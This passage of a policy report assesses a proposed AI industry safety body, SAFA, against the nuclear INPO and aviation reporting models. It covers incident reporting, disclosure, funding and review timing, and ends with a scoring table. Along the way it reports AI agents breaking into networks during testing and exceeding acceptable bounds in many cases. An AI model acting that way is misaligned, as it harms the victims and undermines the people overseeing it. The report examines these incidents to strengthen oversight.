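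Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. He called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" at the United Nations in September, so a veto is a real possibility until January 2029. Strict federal rules would need substantial Republican support or a change of mind at the White House.

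States may supply a regulator sooner. On 18 November California's governor released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Recent California laws also create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

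California could give SAFA the leverage it lacks by accepting its accreditation as one way to meet state rules, much as the NRC accepts accreditation through INPO. A company that left SAFA would then have to meet those rules in a harder way. The state would need the right to withdraw its recognition, or it would be handing a public responsibility to the three largest companies it regulates.

Chief executives could also put pressure on one another. INPO's private ranking works on about twenty companies whose leaders meet as equals. A ranking of three AI companies would be crude, and their leaders already criticise one another in public for commercial reasons. A low rank might put more pressure on a company if its directors, insurers and largest customers also saw it.

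### Reports of near misses

Airlines learn about near misses from staff reports and flight data. AI developers can collect the equivalent of flight data by logging everything an agent does. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old test runs, much as an airline might search its flight data for steep approaches.

The companies have plenty of material to pool. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. That number is manageable, because ASRS handles more than 100,000 aviation reports a year on a few million dollars. But AI lacks a group of experts like the one at ASRS, who read each report, pick out the dangerous ones and warn other companies. The close approaches over Washington show the danger of keeping records without giving anyone that job.

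Altman said in September that accidents with any new technology are unavoidable and that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting about them". So far disclosure has been uneven. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts this with American state laws, which may be poorly suited to such events. Google took about four months to disclose the Gemini break-ins. Anthropic has proposed that developers report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days.

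Requiring companies to report quickly can make them less candid if every report becomes evidence against them. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations but did not say in its plan for the new rules whether officials could use a report against the company that sent it.

The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes offers a tested compromise. For AI, the protection should cover individual engineers as well as companies, since an engineer may know about a danger that managers would prefer not to report. It could also let a company escape blame for recklessness by reporting it first. Excluding deliberate violations, as the FAA does, would mostly solve this problem, although someone would have to decide which violations were deliberate.

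### Secrecy and the public

INPO keeps its ratings secret, and the public can tolerate this partly because the NRC publishes its inspection findings. American AI has no equivalent public inspector, so if SAFA copied INPO's secrecy, people outside the industry would have almost nothing to check its ratings against. Google's delay in disclosing the Gemini break-ins makes it harder to ask the public to trust the industry.

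Some information should stay private. A detailed description of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and the model's developer would not want rivals to read its internal files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the rules for classified findings written before the first one appears, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits.

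Anthropic's proposals would make more information public than INPO does. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and that an independent evaluator publish a review of those reports. Amodei's November essay also proposes public disclosure of serious incidents.

Public ratings could make AI companies guarded with evaluators, as utilities might be if INPO published its ratings. An AI safety body could instead wait a fixed period, say 90 days, before publishing a rating and a list of unresolved serious problems, giving companies time and a strong reason to fix them. The founders could agree to this before they have years of secret ratings to protect, as INPO's members do now.

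### Money that outlasts the scare

INPO's income has been steady from year to year but has slowly lost value to inflation. SAFA's founders could easily afford similar funding. INPO's operating budget was about $110 million in January 2025, or about $37 million a year each if split equally among three members. Hassabis expected a testing body to need substantial funds for skilled staff and large-scale computing, so SAFA might cost several times as much. Even at $500 million a year, each member would pay about $167 million.

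The greater danger is having few paying members. INPO has 22, and losing an average one would cost it about 5 percent of its dues. A body with three equal members would lose a third of its income if one left, and the remaining two might hesitate to criticise each other. A company in financial trouble, or angry about a finding, could credibly threaten to leave. Multi-year commitments, paid in advance into a reserve, would weaken that threat. INPO used its reserves to cover its shortfall in 2023.

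Nguyen and colleagues have a deeper objection to industry money. They compare it to the fees that issuers of securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They want neutral funds to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies to pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as the research organisation RAND to carry out the evaluations.

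INPO partly weakens the case for separate funding, since its members pay for everything and it still gave Peach Bottom the worst rating. But the case is stronger for SAFA, whose founders compete directly, whereas utilities mostly did not. Neutral donors are hard to find. Government money depends on yearly votes, a problem state preparedness programmes have faced, and few foundations could pay for large-scale testing for decades. Much less neutral money would be needed if it covered only the standards, which cost far less than the tests.

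### Inspections that keep up with the models

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, which suits reactors because they change slowly, but AI companies may release new models weeks apart. The number of reviews should still be manageable. If three developers each released a major model every six weeks, SAFA would have about 26 reviews a year, and at 30 days each, about two would be under way at any time. INPO carried out 33 plant evaluations in 2006, though it had about 360 staff and decades of practice.

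Getting the timing of reviews right is harder. The break-ins at Hugging Face, at the three organisations that Claude hacked and at Gemini's victims all happened during testing, so a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent them. It would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's November proposals deal with both problems better than Hassabis's July plan, because they would require companies to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally.

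Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference probably reflects competition. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its lead. If all its rivals waited too, it would not fall behind them. How long companies can wait therefore depends partly on who joins the agreement, since each company outside it makes waiting riskier for those inside.

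A single test also goes out of date quickly. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. INPO has similarly moved toward following plants' operating data between visits. Responsible Care showed the weakness of certifying processes, so SAFA would need both continuous monitoring of how a company works and unannounced tests of what its models do.

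Even the tests still need work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised OpenAI's earlier federal framework for specifying limits on state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessing institutions. SAFA's founders could make a similar mistake by announcing a name and a board before they had inspectors. INPO started small, and SAFA would need time to grow too. An early sign of progress would be hiring evaluators and getting them into the companies.

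### How SAFA's reported design scores

The scores in the table are based on press reports of the plan. "Partly" means that the plan covers some of what the nuclear or aviation record suggests is needed, and "undecided" means that the founders had not settled the matter or that no report describes it. A founding document could change several scores, and INPO itself would have scored poorly on some conditions in its first months.

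| Condition | SAFA's reported design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that members share | New rules after one company's incident affect all, but the companies compete and have no pooled insurance | Partly |
| Every company that could harm the rest | Three founders, with Meta and many makers of open models outside the first round | Not met |
| Expert inspectors with access | Would accredit auditors and may test models, but no report mentions guaranteed access | Undecided |
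| Consequences for ignoring a finding | No stated enforcement powers, government supervisor or role for insurers | Not met |
| Reports of near misses | Would write rules for reporting incidents, with no known protection for staff who report | Partly |
| Secrecy balanced by public information | No report says what SAFA would publish | Undecided |
| Steady money | Founders can afford it, but no report mentions a long-term commitment | Undecided |
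| Inspections fast enough for AI | Would support testing before release, with no known provision for models in training or internal use | Partly |
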